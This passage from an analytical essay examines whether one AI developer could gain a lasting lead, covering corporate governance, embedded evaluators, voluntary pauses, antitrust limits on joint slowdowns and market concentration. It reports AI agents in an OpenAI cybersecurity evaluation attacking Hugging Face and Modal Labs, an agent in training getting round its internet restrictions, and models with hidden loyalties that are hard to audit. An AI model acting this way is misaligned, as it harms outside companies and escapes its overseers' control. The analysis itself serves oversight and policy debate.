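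A month after the essay, Anthropic tried to hold a democracy to such limits. It lost its federal work after refusing to give the military unfettered access to its models, as Desmarais (2026) recounts in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here's what's changing*. OpenAI then signed a deal with the Department of War to take its place. A government that can switch suppliers has less need to accept any one company's conditions, and a government with its own frontier models would not need to accept any company's conditions.

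Amodei's proposals would also help his company. Export controls hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors, and governments are among its customers. Quartz reads the essay partly as an attempt to position Anthropic as the only company that voices its concerns. Frazier (2026), in *How to Handle "The Adolescence of Technology" Like Adults*, finds much of the essay sensible but shares Sacks's worry that costly safety rules can favour established companies.

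Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said on a podcast in February 2026 that power was concentrating in a few AI companies "almost overnight, almost by accident", and that this made him somewhat uncomfortable, according to Angelo (2026) in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei expresses deep discomfort*. He added that warning about risks was not in Anthropic's commercial interest. Yet Anthropic had raised money partly on the prospect of such concentration. In a pitch to investors, which Amadori and colleagues quote from TechCrunch, it predicted that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up".

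### Why a careful company would need binding

Anthropic justifies building a technology it considers dangerous by arguing that powerful AI may be coming regardless, in which case it is better to have safety-focused developers at the frontier. Bostrom argued that such a developer, if it gained a large lead, could use some of it to take precautions. But it might not, because executives leave, investors want returns, and people who have just won may convince themselves that they should keep what they have. Amodei himself writes that ordinary corporate governance, which exists to protect shareholders and prevent abuses such as fraud, is "unlikely to be up to the task". He suggests that AI companies promise publicly, perhaps in their governing documents, not to stockpile military hardware, let individuals use huge amounts of computing power without accountability, or use their products to spread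 propaganda in their own favor.

A company can withdraw a promise as easily as it made one, unless someone else has the power to stop it. The most important facts about each commitment are therefore who can change it and whether the company needs anyone's consent to do so.

### Stopping to help a rival

In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first, and to help it instead. OpenAI would settle the details case by case, but a typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the other project would succeed within two years. OpenAI wanted to avoid a late race that left no time for safety. *An Open Letter*, published by critics of the company at Not For Private Gain, quotes Greg Brockman, now OpenAI's president, explaining that the goal was to make sure AGI went well for the world, not to be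 the ones to build it.

In the model from *Racing to the Precipice*, a merger between the two leading teams can make everyone safer. OpenAI has promised to stop competing with a rival and start assisting it if the rival is close to building AGI and shares the right values. But OpenAI would decide whether a rival met those conditions, so it could find a reason to keep competing. The promise also restrains only the runner-up, because a developer in the lead has nobody to assist. If the promise worked as intended, the leader would gain the runner-up's help and lose its closest competitor.

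OpenAI can probably weaken the promise on its own. Desmarais points out that OpenAI's April 2026 principles do not mention stepping aside. Altman wrote only that OpenAI expected to collaborate at times with other AGI efforts until they had sufficiently solved serious safety problems. But OpenAI had not withdrawn the Charter, which was still on its website in August 2026. In a 2025 legal agreement, it had also agreed to publish the Charter as a description of the principles it would use to carry out its mission. That agreement requires advance notice of a change to the mission but does not mention changes to the Charter. In September 2026, Not For Private Gain (2026) asked OpenAI to confirm that it still stood by the promise and explain how it would keep it.

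### Control by a nonprofit or a trust

OpenAI began as a nonprofit in 2015 and later created a for-profit subsidiary to raise money. In October 2025 it turned that subsidiary into a public benefit corporation, a company that pursues a stated public purpose as well as profit. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities, agreed not to object if OpenAI met certain conditions. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) contains the most detailed conditions.

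The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, holds special shares that give it the sole power to appoint the company's directors and the power to remove them. The company needs the foundation's written approval to change its mission, which is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity. On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only that mission, not shareholders' financial interests. A safety committee of the foundation's board can halt a model's release even if the model meets the company's own risk thresholds.

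So the company's managers cannot remove these limits alone. The foundation could, by consenting to a change of mission or giving up its special shares. It must give California's attorney general 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of mission or control, and the attorney general can hire experts at the foundation's expense to review the plan. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) adds that Delaware will also get advance notice of significant changes in governance. Notice gives officials time to go to court, though it does not give them a veto. The California agreement ends only if both sides consent in writing, which makes it harder for OpenAI to escape than any of its voluntary promises.

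However, the foundation and the company have nearly the same directors. The *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review of the agreement's first year, reports that only two of the foundation's 11 directors do not also sit on the company's board. They are Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, and Paul Christiano, whom the foundation appointed in September 2026, about six weeks before the deadline for adding a second. When the company asks for the foundation's approval, most of the people deciding are therefore the company's own directors. Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the foundation's control "is illusory", because he saw no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the company.

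Kolter has since testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman that the safety committee had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed, and that nobody had pushed back. Not For Private Gain reports this testimony but finds the Hugging Face attack less reassuring. On 27 June 2026, OpenAI's responders linked suspicious activity by its agents to a cybersecurity evaluation but advised that there was no need to stop it. On 4 July the agents crashed an internal server. OpenAI repaired it and resumed the evaluations three days later, and the attack followed within a week. Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the committee had heard about any of this. Its members work part-time, and Not For Private Gain found no public sign that they have their own staff to oversee the company.

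In November 2023 an earlier board of OpenAI's nonprofit dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, but he was back within five days, after nearly all the staff threatened to leave for Microsoft. The directors had the legal authority to replace him but could not run the company without its employees. If AI did most of the employees' work, it would be harder for them to reverse a board's decision or resist a bad chief executive by threatening to resign.

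Anthropic uses a different arrangement, the Long-Term Benefit Trust. In the design it published in 2023, trustees with no financial stake in the company would elect a growing share of its directors, eventually a majority. Management could not abolish the trust by itself, but a large enough majority of shareholders could change it without the trustees' consent. The trust's independence therefore depends partly on who owns the shares. Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026, in an offering that Mint's *ChatGPT's free tier to stay, but OpenAI to push subscriptions, ads* calls the biggest in history. The new investors' influence over the trust depends on the voting rights that came with their shares.

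### Outsiders in the building

Directors can act only on what they know, and most of that comes from the company. In an essay on 12 September 2026, Amodei called for slower development and wrote that AI companies should bring in outside evaluators to report incidents and track safety practices. He said Anthropic would do this whether or not others did. Altman said shortly afterwards that OpenAI would do the same, according to WYSO's *Anthropic and OpenAI CEOs call for AI development to slow down* (2026).

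In *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, on 16 November, OpenAI named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as its first evaluators. Their job is to assess models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring. OpenAI also published protocols for their work on its premises, their discussions with employees, conflicts of interest, disputes and publication.

An evaluator inside the company could examine models that nobody outside can use. That would help with the first test of readiness, which is seeing what a dominant developer does. In July, it might also have asked why OpenAI was not running its usual monitors of agents' reasoning on the evaluations that led to the attack, but it could not have ordered OpenAI to stop.

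The company invited the evaluators under a voluntary pledge, so it can end the arrangement on its own. An evaluator that depends on continued access may soften its criticism. Expelling one after a critical report would be embarrassing, but a company with an unassailable lead might not care much. If a law required evaluators and a public body chose them, the company would have to change the law or defy it to remove them.

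### Models that refuse

Another approach is to build limits into the AI itself. O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues argue in *Law-Following AI* (2025) that developers should design AI agents to obey a broad set of laws, even when the people they work for order them to break those laws. They worry about "AI henchmen", agents loyal to their employer and willing to break the law for it. They are particularly concerned about governments, because a president who could order AI agents to commit crimes would not need human officials willing to commit them. They propose giving AI agents legal duties without giving them rights or treating them as people.

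In the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026, Anthropic extends a similar idea beyond the law. It instructs the models to refuse to help anyone, including Anthropic, seize power illegitimately. Claude is meant to see itself as one of the many hands that a power grab has traditionally needed. If every frontier model behaved this way, AI might preserve some of the resistance that soldiers and officials now provide.

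However, Anthropic can rewrite its constitution or train a different model, and it already exempts some specialised models. The limits therefore protect better against customers, or an employee acting alone, than against a company's leaders acting together. O'Keefe and colleagues propose legal support, such as allowing governments to use AI agents for some work only if the agents follow the law. A developer could not cancel such a rule, but the government it restrained might.

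A ruler who controls the legislature can also make an illegitimate power grab legal, and an AI agent that only followed the law would then help with it. A model that judged legitimacy for itself might refuse, but it would be making a political decision that nobody had elected it to make, and its judgment would reflect the views of the few people who trained it. That would worry MacAskill, who thinks those people could hold much of the power in an AI-run society.

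Even a good constitution does little good if the model secretly follows other instructions. A hidden loyalty is a tendency to serve one person or organisation while appearing to serve everyone. In the story of Apex AI, the company's systems favoured Apex and nobody could tell. Auditors could look for such loyalties by reviewing how a developer trained a model, testing whether it treated some people's interests differently, and studying its internal workings. They would also have to confirm that the developer was using the same model they had examined. These methods are still immature, and a clean audit would not prove that a model had no hidden loyalties. Developers can also refuse an audit unless the law or a powerful customer requires one.

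### How earlier promises have fared

OpenAI once capped its investors' profits, at 100 times the original investment for its first investors, and anything above the cap would go to the nonprofit. This was somewhat like a windfall clause, since it mattered only if OpenAI became extraordinarily rich. The 2025 restructuring replaced the capped stakes with ordinary shares. The foundation's stake was worth nearly $200 billion by September 2026, according to Not For Private Gain. But if OpenAI won everything, the foundation would get a fixed fraction of the gains instead of nearly all the gains above the cap.

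OpenAI's chairman, Bret Taylor, said the change simplified the company and gave the nonprofit "a direct path to major resources before AGI arrives", as Virginia Business reported. Altman had given staff another reason in May 2025, writing that the cap made sense when it looked as if one AGI effort might dominate, but not in a world with many great AGI companies. Removing the cap took little from the public unless he was wrong and one company comes to dominate, the only outcome in which the cap would have mattered. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) called the result contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission but a substantial improvement on the company's original plan, which lacked the concessions that the attorneys general obtained.

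Another provision, in OpenAI's contract with Microsoft, would have ended Microsoft's commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI achieved AGI. Willison (2026) traced the clause from 2019 to its apparent end in April 2026.

Anthropic had promised to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate for its models' risks. In February 2026 it rewrote its safety policy, and Semafor reported that it would now pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors. Anthropic argued that if it stopped while less careful developers carried on, they would set the pace of development and the world would be no safer. This serious argument follows directly from the case for having a careful company in front. The weaker policy would matter most in a winner-take-all outcome, because a dominant developer has a significant lead by definition. But Anthropic would judge the size of its own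 lead, and it could rewrite the policy again.

OpenAI had also promised to update its Preparedness Framework, its policy on dangerous capabilities, before any model reached the "critical" level. In September 2026 it classified Astra as critical for cybersecurity without having done so. According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI had to improvise the safeguards, although it had announced in August that it would revise the policy and slow its training in the meantime. In May it had published a narrower framework to comply with Californian and European law. California can penalise OpenAI for breaking the narrower framework, but that framework omits the Preparedness Framework's promise to stop developing a model that reaches a critical level.

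In each case the company had plausible reasons, and the decision was largely its own. The companies changed promises that competition had made expensive or awkward to keep. That is discouraging, since a commitment is only useful if it holds when keeping it is expensive. But Anthropic accepted the loss of federal business rather than drop its military limits, and OpenAI paused training and postponed its share sale to 2027, citing safety.

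Commercial pressure is likely to grow. In December 2026 Brockman told OpenAI's staff that revenue would be their most important business metric, though he also told them to resist pressures that got in the way of the mission. A few days earlier, he and Altman had written in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* that superintelligence's capabilities should be limited relative to people's. According to The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4*, they would rather never build superintelligence than give up humanity's control over its future, and they want every frontier developer to make the same commitment. OpenAI proposes to set the thresholds partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, and to publish its own results. Publication would help outsiders notice if OpenAI passed a threshold without the promised safeguards, but it would not give them the power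 to stop the company.

### Would rivals let anyone win?

Even a leader that kept all its promises at home might look like a threat to other states. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that a state would try to sabotage a rival's project before it produced a monopoly on superintelligence. The state could begin with spying and covert interference in training, go on to cyberattacks on data centres or their power supply, and finally bomb the data centres. Hendrycks and his co-authors call the resulting standoff "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. They expect the threat of sabotage to deter states from trying to win, and consider an open bid for dominance dangerous whoever makes it.

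This directly challenges Amodei's plan, because a Chinese government that shared his view of a runaway lead would have a strong reason to attack before the democracies gained one. The challenge also applies to a careful company, because Beijing would probably not trust an American company's charter to stop the American government from taking its models.

One reply is that sabotage might not work. A state can count missile silos from space, but progress in AI can come from better software, which leaves few outward signs. A rival might attack a harmless project or miss a dangerous one. The leader could also spread its work over many sites and keep protected copies of its models, so that an attack would delay the project without ending it. Bombing an American data centre would also risk war with a nuclear power. These points weaken the claim that no one could win, but a state that doubted it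 could sabotage a project later would be tempted to strike early.

In a passage that Amadori and colleagues quote, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, proposes that the United States offer China a deal once it is clear that America will win decisively. America would share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence and promise not to interfere in China's affairs, and China would accept limits on the spread of the technology. He hopes this would prevent a last-ditch military attempt to sabotage the Western effort. But that is also when China would have the most to gain from sabotage and the least reason to believe that America would keep its word, much as the Soviet Union distrusted the Baruch Plan. China could more easily trust an offer made earlier, while it could still refuse.

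Hendrycks and his co-authors suggest making the standoff more stable by distinguishing threatening projects from acceptable uses of AI, allowing inspections, and building data centres far from cities. Inspections could also help convince other countries that a leader is keeping to its limits. Beijing would be unlikely to trust evaluators invited by OpenAI or Anthropic, so a leader that wanted to reassure its rivals would have to admit inspectors those rivals trusted and give them enough access to detect a secret attempt to break away.

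## The case for slowing AI until the institutions exist

Most of the safeguards that would make a winner tolerable do not exist yet, including inspectors whom both Washington and Beijing would trust. Some people want to slow AI down until those safeguards exist. They argue that society can end a delay at any time but cannot undo one developer's lead once nobody can close it. On this view, someone who cannot tell whether AI needs slowing should risk a needless delay rather than a permanent winner.

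Delay also does permanent harm. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) recalls that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. Patients who die during a delay do not benefit when it ends. The argument from order therefore supports a short delay just before a lasting lead becomes possible more strongly than a long one that starts too early. A short delay requires some way to recognise that moment.

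### From an option to a ban

The mildest version of this case asks only for the means to slow down. On 28 July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of frontier developers, including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, published the statement *Pacing the Frontier* (Nolan 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to pace automated AI development, but did not yet ask anyone to slow down. Reece (2026) quotes their reason, that society may need "the option to buy time".

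In September, Amodei argued that developers should improve their models more slowly so that safety work could keep up. His reasons were that AI was speeding up AI research and that OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He would let training continue, and he expects progress would still seem fast. He thinks a pause made little sense in 2023 because models could not yet deceive people or act coherently on their own, so researchers would have had little to study.

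In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei (2026) outlined a federal law. It would include the power to block dangerous models, which he had already asked for in June, and would require companies to assess a model's risks before training it. Companies would also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help build a more capable one. Amodei compared this wait to "a control rod" in a reactor (quoted in Gupta, *Anthropic CEO calls for AI 'speed limits', delays next frontier model*). Anthropic already imposes a 14-day wait on itself.

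Even if a model could build its successor instantly, a 90-day wait between generations would allow only about four generations a year. A 60-day wait would allow about six, and a 14-day wait would allow 26. The rule doesn't limit how much each generation can improve, so one very large improvement could still put a developer far ahead.

OpenAI's proposal of the same day would require developers to prove their safeguards work before moving to each new level of capability. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) compares the two plans. UA.News' Chinese edition points out that OpenAI does not explain what governments would do or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

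Others want a ban on developing superintelligence. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for one until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely. More than 50,000 people signed it, according to the AI Safety Newsletter. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have proposed a bill to outlaw superintelligence permanently. Casar promoted the bill in reply to Amodei's November essay, as Common Dreams reported in *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026).

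Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded the Institute, makes a longer case in his 2025 essay *Keep the Future Human*. He would ban systems that combine high intelligence, generality and autonomy, but allow powerful tools that lack this combination. To enforce this, he would cap the computing power anyone could use to train or run a model, and make developers of the riskiest systems strictly liable for harm. If the ban held, nobody could win by building superintelligence, though one company could still dominate the market for the permitted tools.

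Amodei rejects a full pause as "both infeasible and undesirable" because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes developers can build it safely. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz complains in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that this mixes up two questions. He wants Amodei to say whether a pause would be undesirable only if China carried on, or even if everyone stopped.

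### What a slowdown would have to specify

In June 2026 Anthropic wrote that a credible pause must specify what triggers it, what lifts it and who adjudicates (quoted in Felstead, 2026, *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*). It must also specify what developers are to slow and how others can check that they are doing so.

Delaying only public releases would leave a developer free to keep using better models in-house. A law could instead limit the computing power companies use to improve their models. Inspectors can count chips and measure electricity, but developers keep finding ways to get more from the same computers, so a fixed limit would constrain them less over time. Amodei prefers forbidding companies from training or deploying models above set capability levels without matching safeguards. This rule would address the danger more directly, but a developer may not know what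 a model can do until after training it.

A date, an accident or a failed safety test could trigger a slowdown. An accident is the easiest of these to recognise, but by then someone may already have been harmed. A developer could gain a lead that no rival could close with models that passed every safety test, so a slowdown meant to prevent a single winner would also require monitoring how far ahead the leading developer was.

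Checking that a training run has stopped is easiest inside a company that cooperates. Anthropic and OpenAI have both pledged to admit embedded evaluators, who could confirm this. Mowshowitz writes that the companies are not giving them the full access of an employee, partly to protect trade secrets. Evaluators at one company would also know nothing about a project hidden elsewhere. Checking other countries would be harder. Inspectors could find a large data centre, but they would need to know what its computers were doing, since the same machines can run an existing model for customers or train a new one.

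An agency with the power to end the slowdown could choose the winner by letting one developer resume before the others. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video start-up Argil, objects that Amodei has a plan for aligning AI but none for aligning the officials who would control it, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). This is a fair worry, because Nolan found few rules and little transparency in the Trump administration's restrictions on Anthropic's and OpenAI's models that summer. Published criteria and a right of appeal to a court would help.

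### Why competitors cannot simply agree to stop

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American competition law, forbids agreements that restrain trade. Felstead explains that courts usually weigh an agreement's benefits to competition against its harms. They condemn a few kinds of agreement without considering the reasons for them. An agreement between competitors to limit output is a classic example. A joint pause is an agreement between competitors to stop developing and releasing products, so a court might condemn it too.

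The legal risk depends on how firmly the companies commit. Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett have proposed a scheme in which a developer stops work on any model that fails a test for dangerous capabilities and notifies the others, who pause work on similar models. They all resume once the models meet agreed safety thresholds. If each company decided for itself whether to pause, there would be no agreement to prosecute. A formal contract among the companies would carry the most risk. Each company could instead sign a separate contract with the same auditor, who would run the tests and trigger the pauses. Felstead considers this easier to defend, although one company's failed test would still stop another's work.

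Firm commitments, notices to competitors, inspections and penalties would make a pause more effective. They would also help a prosecutor prove that the companies had made an agreement.

Good intentions might not protect AI companies from antitrust liability if they agree to slow down together. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, an engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected this defence as an attack on the basic policy of the Sherman Act. A court might be more sympathetic to fears of an AI catastrophe, but a company that wrongly expected such sympathy could face years of litigation and triple damages.

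In *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, Felstead (2025) suggests that the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission issue guidance on when they would weigh the benefits of a pause instead of condemning it outright. The two agencies have opened a public inquiry into their approach to collaboration between competitors. Guidance would give companies some reassurance, but state attorneys general could still sue. Felstead also discusses safe harbours modelled on existing rules for sharing information and doing joint research. He thinks the cleanest remedy would be for Congress to require developers to stop at set thresholds, because obeying a law is not a conspiracy. He does not want a general exemption, which companies could use as cover for ordinary collusion.

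A dominant developer would not have this legal problem, because it could slow down without anyone else's agreement. Competition law is an obstacle earlier, during a close race, when a joint slowdown might still prevent one company from winning.

### The pauses of 2026

Several companies slowed down on their own in 2026. Altman said the Hugging Face attack had forced OpenAI to pause its training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. The agents in that attack had also broken into a second company, Modal Labs. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* describes a two-week pause in part of its training and a longer hold, until 28 August, on its largest planned run. The Press Trust of India reported that OpenAI stopped more work in September after an agent in training got round its internet restrictions and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI says this pause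 put it at a real competitive disadvantage.

Anthropic's pause was different because no accident triggered it. Anthropic postponed the first and most expensive stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Delays New AI Model Training To Boost Safety and Security* reports that the company assigned more than 100 additional employees to safety and security work, and that it had found and fixed over 18,000 security issues.

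These pauses show that a leading company can stop expensive work for weeks and use the time productively. Anthropic's shares even rose on the day it announced the delay, as Gupta notes. But smaller research projects continued, and Anthropic alone will judge in January whether it has made enough progress to resume. Not every competitor followed, either. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker.

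Six weeks is a lot to give up in a race where, by Amodei's estimate, the leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, but it is short enough to leave Anthropic a good chance of catching up. No company is yet known to have stopped when it expected that continuing would make its lead permanent.

### If China carries on

Amodei estimates that American developers are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones, which limits how long they can delay their work on their own without losing the lead. If they stopped completely and Chinese developers kept going at the same speed, the lead would disappear in six to twelve months. If they worked at half speed, the lead would last twice as long, but the total delay would still be only six to twelve months. Amodei hopes for "an extra year or two", but a lead of that size would allow a year at most.

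Amodei already favoured chip controls and a crackdown on distillation, which would extend the American lead over China, and The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he also wants stronger protection against model theft. Chinese developers might also slow down if they had fewer new American models to learn from. Mowshowitz thinks the American lead is larger than Amodei suggests, and doubts that China would push the frontier much further after catching up. If Mowshowitz is right, a short American slowdown would be fairly safe, though a mistake could give the lead to the Chinese government, which Amodei considers the greatest danger.

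A longer delay would need China's cooperation. Some experts suggest a deal like nuclear arms control, with limits on both sides and a way to verify them. China has a reason to consider one, because the country that is behind gains most from rules that hold back the leader. In September the two governments agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. The channel might help them handle an accident, but it would not show either side whether the other had stopped training.

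### Who keeps the lead

A slowdown could also protect whoever is ahead when it begins. Amodei himself says one advantage of coordinated pacing is that companies would not have to sacrifice their commercial position. Le Pogam, like Sacks, fears that the rules would entrench established companies. Critics found new evidence for this in October 2026, when a draft bill that Anthropic was promoting in Congress became public. One of Anthropic's lobbyists then promised to revise it, according to UA.News' Chinese edition. The economist Alex Tabarrok is less worried. He argues that companies usually capture regulation slowly and in private, whereas politicians are debating AI in public and voters are wary of the industry.

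Whether a slowdown narrows the leader's advantage depends on its design. If every developer pauses for the same length of time, the gaps between them stay the same. A fixed ceiling on capability lets the others catch up with the leader. A waiting period for models that advance the frontier also holds back the leader more than its followers. But the leader could still use the time to sign up customers, buy chips and acquire smaller companies, so a slowdown would not replace the merger reviews and contract rules that pluralists want.

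### What would fill the time

Extra time does not create institutions by itself. More than three years after the Future of Life Institute first called for a pause, Amodei was still asking Congress for a basic law on frontier AI in his November essay. The politics may be changing, since Democrats will control both houses from January 2027 (Parekh 2026, *AI*). Opposition remains, including from Jensen Huang, chief executive of Nvidia, which would sell fewer chips if developers trained fewer models.

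The rule for ending a slowdown could affect whether people support a new regulator or obstruct it. If the slowdown ended on a fixed date, companies that disliked regulation could wait it out. If it ended only when a regulator could inspect their models, they would have a reason to help set one up. But people who wanted AI development to stop altogether could then prolong the slowdown by blocking the regulator. The conditions in the 2025 statement could be disputed indefinitely, because the statement does not define strong public support or specify who would measure it.

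Amodei's thresholds are more specific, since each would require particular safeguards. They would give companies a reason to make their models safer and more secure, but no reason to help create a tax on a winner's profits or a way to replace its leaders. A developer could meet every safety standard and resume training before either existed.

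## Would one developer pull ahead and stay ahead?

The missing institutions matter much more if one developer can gain a lasting lead. This could happen in two main ways. The cost of frontier AI could rise until the market had room for only one seller, or the first developer to automate AI research could improve its models too fast for anyone to keep up. The past three years of competition are fairly good evidence against the first possibility so far, but much less is known about the second.

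### Why the market might have room for only one

Training a frontier model is very expensive, but letting one more customer use it costs little. *Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024), an economic study of the market for AI models, argues that this could push the industry towards natural monopoly. Five developers with similar models must each pay for training, whereas a single firm could pay once and serve everyone. The same model can also edit text, check code and plan holidays, so its developer can spread the cost of training over many industries.

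The cost of training a frontier model has risen steeply. Grogan gives estimates of $43,000 for OpenAI's GPT-2 in 2019, $60–100 million for GPT-4 in 2023 and about $500 million for GPT-4.5 in 2025. Suppose developers together earn $100 billion a year before training costs, and each must spend $20 billion a year to stay at the frontier. At most five can break even. If the cost triples while earnings only double, at most three can.

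In 2024 Korinek and Vipra could not tell whether costs or revenue would grow faster. Revenue seems to have kept up. Their study cites an estimate of $3 billion for the whole generative AI market in 2023. By September 2026, if press reports are right, Anthropic and OpenAI alone had annualised revenue of about $135 billion, or 45 times as much. Spending on computing power for frontier models had been slightly more than tripling each year, which would raise it about 30-fold in three years. The comparison is rough because the 2023 estimate may have covered different products.

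A newcomer also needs chips, researchers and data. Researchers prefer to work where there is plenty of computing power, so a new company often has to pay them a premium to leave a market leader. By 2024, 79% of American news sites were blocking the software OpenAI used to collect text, which suggests that newcomers can no longer freely gather everything the first developers could.

Conversations with users provide more training data, so a popular model might improve faster and attract still more users. But Korinek and Vipra doubt that this data is the main source of better models, and they cite work by the economist Joshua Gans showing that it can even help a follower. If each extra conversation improves a model less than the one before, a company with few users gains more from its next thousand conversations than the leader does. AI models also lack the network effects that helped social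 media companies dominate, because a person who uses ChatGPT gains little when a stranger joins.

Korinek and Vipra warn that fierce competition may not last. Many online platforms lost money for years before most of them gave up and the survivors began to earn monopoly profits. Still, an early lead in AI sales has not guaranteed lasting dominance. At the end of 2023, OpenAI and Microsoft, which sold products based on OpenAI's models, together had 69% of the market. Less than three years later, Anthropic's reported revenue was close to OpenAI's. Elon Musk's xAI reached third place in a popular ranking of models only 17 months after it was founded, although few people could have funded such a company.

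### Companies that never become too big to run

Large companies are hard to run because staff pursue their own interests, managers have to supervise them, and coordination costs rise faster than the number of people. Wei Dai (2019) argues in *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale* that AGI would remove most of these costs. If all of a company's workers were AGIs loyal to its chief executive, they would have no reason to mislead one another or protect their own departments.

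Such a company could keep expanding into other industries. Mergers would also make it more efficient. When one monopoly buys from another, it pays a mark-up that raises its own prices, but if the two merge, one division can supply the other at cost. Judging by efficiency alone, Wei Dai sees no reason why copies of one AGI should not control the whole economy. He thinks some countries might nationalise all their productive resources and put them under a single AGI to outcompete the rest.

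This explains why a company or country might grow enormous, but not why only one would. If several had equally good AGI, each could expand in the same way, and the result might be several very large powers. A single winner would also need a lead in capability.

### How rivals catch up

Ideas spread quickly when developers publish them. According to Grogan, DeepSeek built its cheap reasoning model on an earlier model that had 671 billion parameters but used only 37 billion at each step. DeepSeek also saved computing power by training with less precise arithmetic, and it published both methods. But catching up probably costs more than DeepSeek's low reported figure suggests. Korinek and Vipra note that such estimates usually leave out the trial runs before the final training run.

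American developers published much more of their research before ChatGPT's success gave them a reason to keep secrets. Their employees still carry ideas from one company to another, as when former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic. A developer that automated its research would have fewer employees for rivals to hire.

Rivals can also distil the leader's model if it is on sale. Customers can weaken the leader by using several suppliers. Grogan expects businesses to switch easily, but Korinek and Vipra think habit makes users hard to persuade to switch. Both could be right about different customers. A business that pays by use can send each task to whichever model does it best, while a person with a flat monthly subscription has less reason to buy a second one. In *AI #197*, Mowshowitz judged OpenAI's new GPT-6.2 Astra intelligent but in many ways less useful than before, and he mostly kept using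 Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5.

Most of these ways of catching up would give rivals little help if the leading developer kept its methods secret, its best model in-house and its staff small.

### Who has led so far

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, combines more than 50 benchmarks into a single Capabilities Index. GPT-4 led the index for 352 days after its release in March 2023. Seventeen other models held the lead between then and June 2026, and their median time in the lead was about seven weeks. Of these, OpenAI's o1 led the longest, at 98 days.

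The leading company changed less often than the leading model, because a new leading model often comes from the company that already led. According to Epoch AI's record scores, OpenAI led from 10 June 2025 to 9 June 2026, except for 23 days when Google's Gemini 3 Pro was ahead. In April 2026 OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro scored about 161, only five points more than the best model from any other company. Record scores had been rising by about 15 points a year, so the lead was equivalent to about four months of progress. In June Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 drew level. It was 0.8 points ahead of GPT-5.5 Pro in one version of Epoch's figures and 0.3 points behind in another, both well within the margin of error.

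The lead kept changing in the autumn. Google announced Gemini 4 Carbon on 28 October and said it had taken first place on another index, run by Artificial Analysis, with a score of 59 (PYMNTS's *Google Tops AI Smarts Ranking as OpenAI Slashes Prices*). Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 then overtook it with a score of 65 (PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*).

Users see even less difference. On the website Arena, people compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. In the 16–22 November scores published in ITHome's weekly AI model ranking (2026), Google's best model led Meta's by 16 points and Anthropic's by 21. By the standard formula for such ratings, it would win about 52% of votes against Meta's model and 53% against Anthropic's. OpenAI had no model in the top ten, so the ranking probably reflects users' tastes as well as capability.

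Open-weight models are further behind. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) puts the average delay since January 2026 at four months, up from three in their previous estimate. The true delay may be longer, because the average gap in scores was 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart. According to Epoch AI, Chinese models have trailed American ones by four to 14 months since 2023, with an average of seven. Grogan's claim that open models had already reached the frontier is therefore overstated, though no developer has been far enough ahead for long enough to count as a winner.

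All of this happened while people still did most AI research. Korinek and Vipra think recursive self-improvement could give one developer a large monopoly if further progress did not become harder too quickly.

### Illustration 1: what becomes of a four-month lead

Suppose that a leader is four months ahead of its closest rival when it automates its research, and that it then progresses f times as fast as before. The rival continues at the old pace, so it takes four months to reach the point where it can automate too. In that time the leader makes as much progress as it would once have made in 4f months:

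gap = 4 × f months of progress at the old pace

If f is 2, the gap is eight months, about the time between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. If f is 10, the gap is 40 months, roughly as if the rival had just built GPT-4, which was released in March 2023, while the leader had the best models of July 2026.

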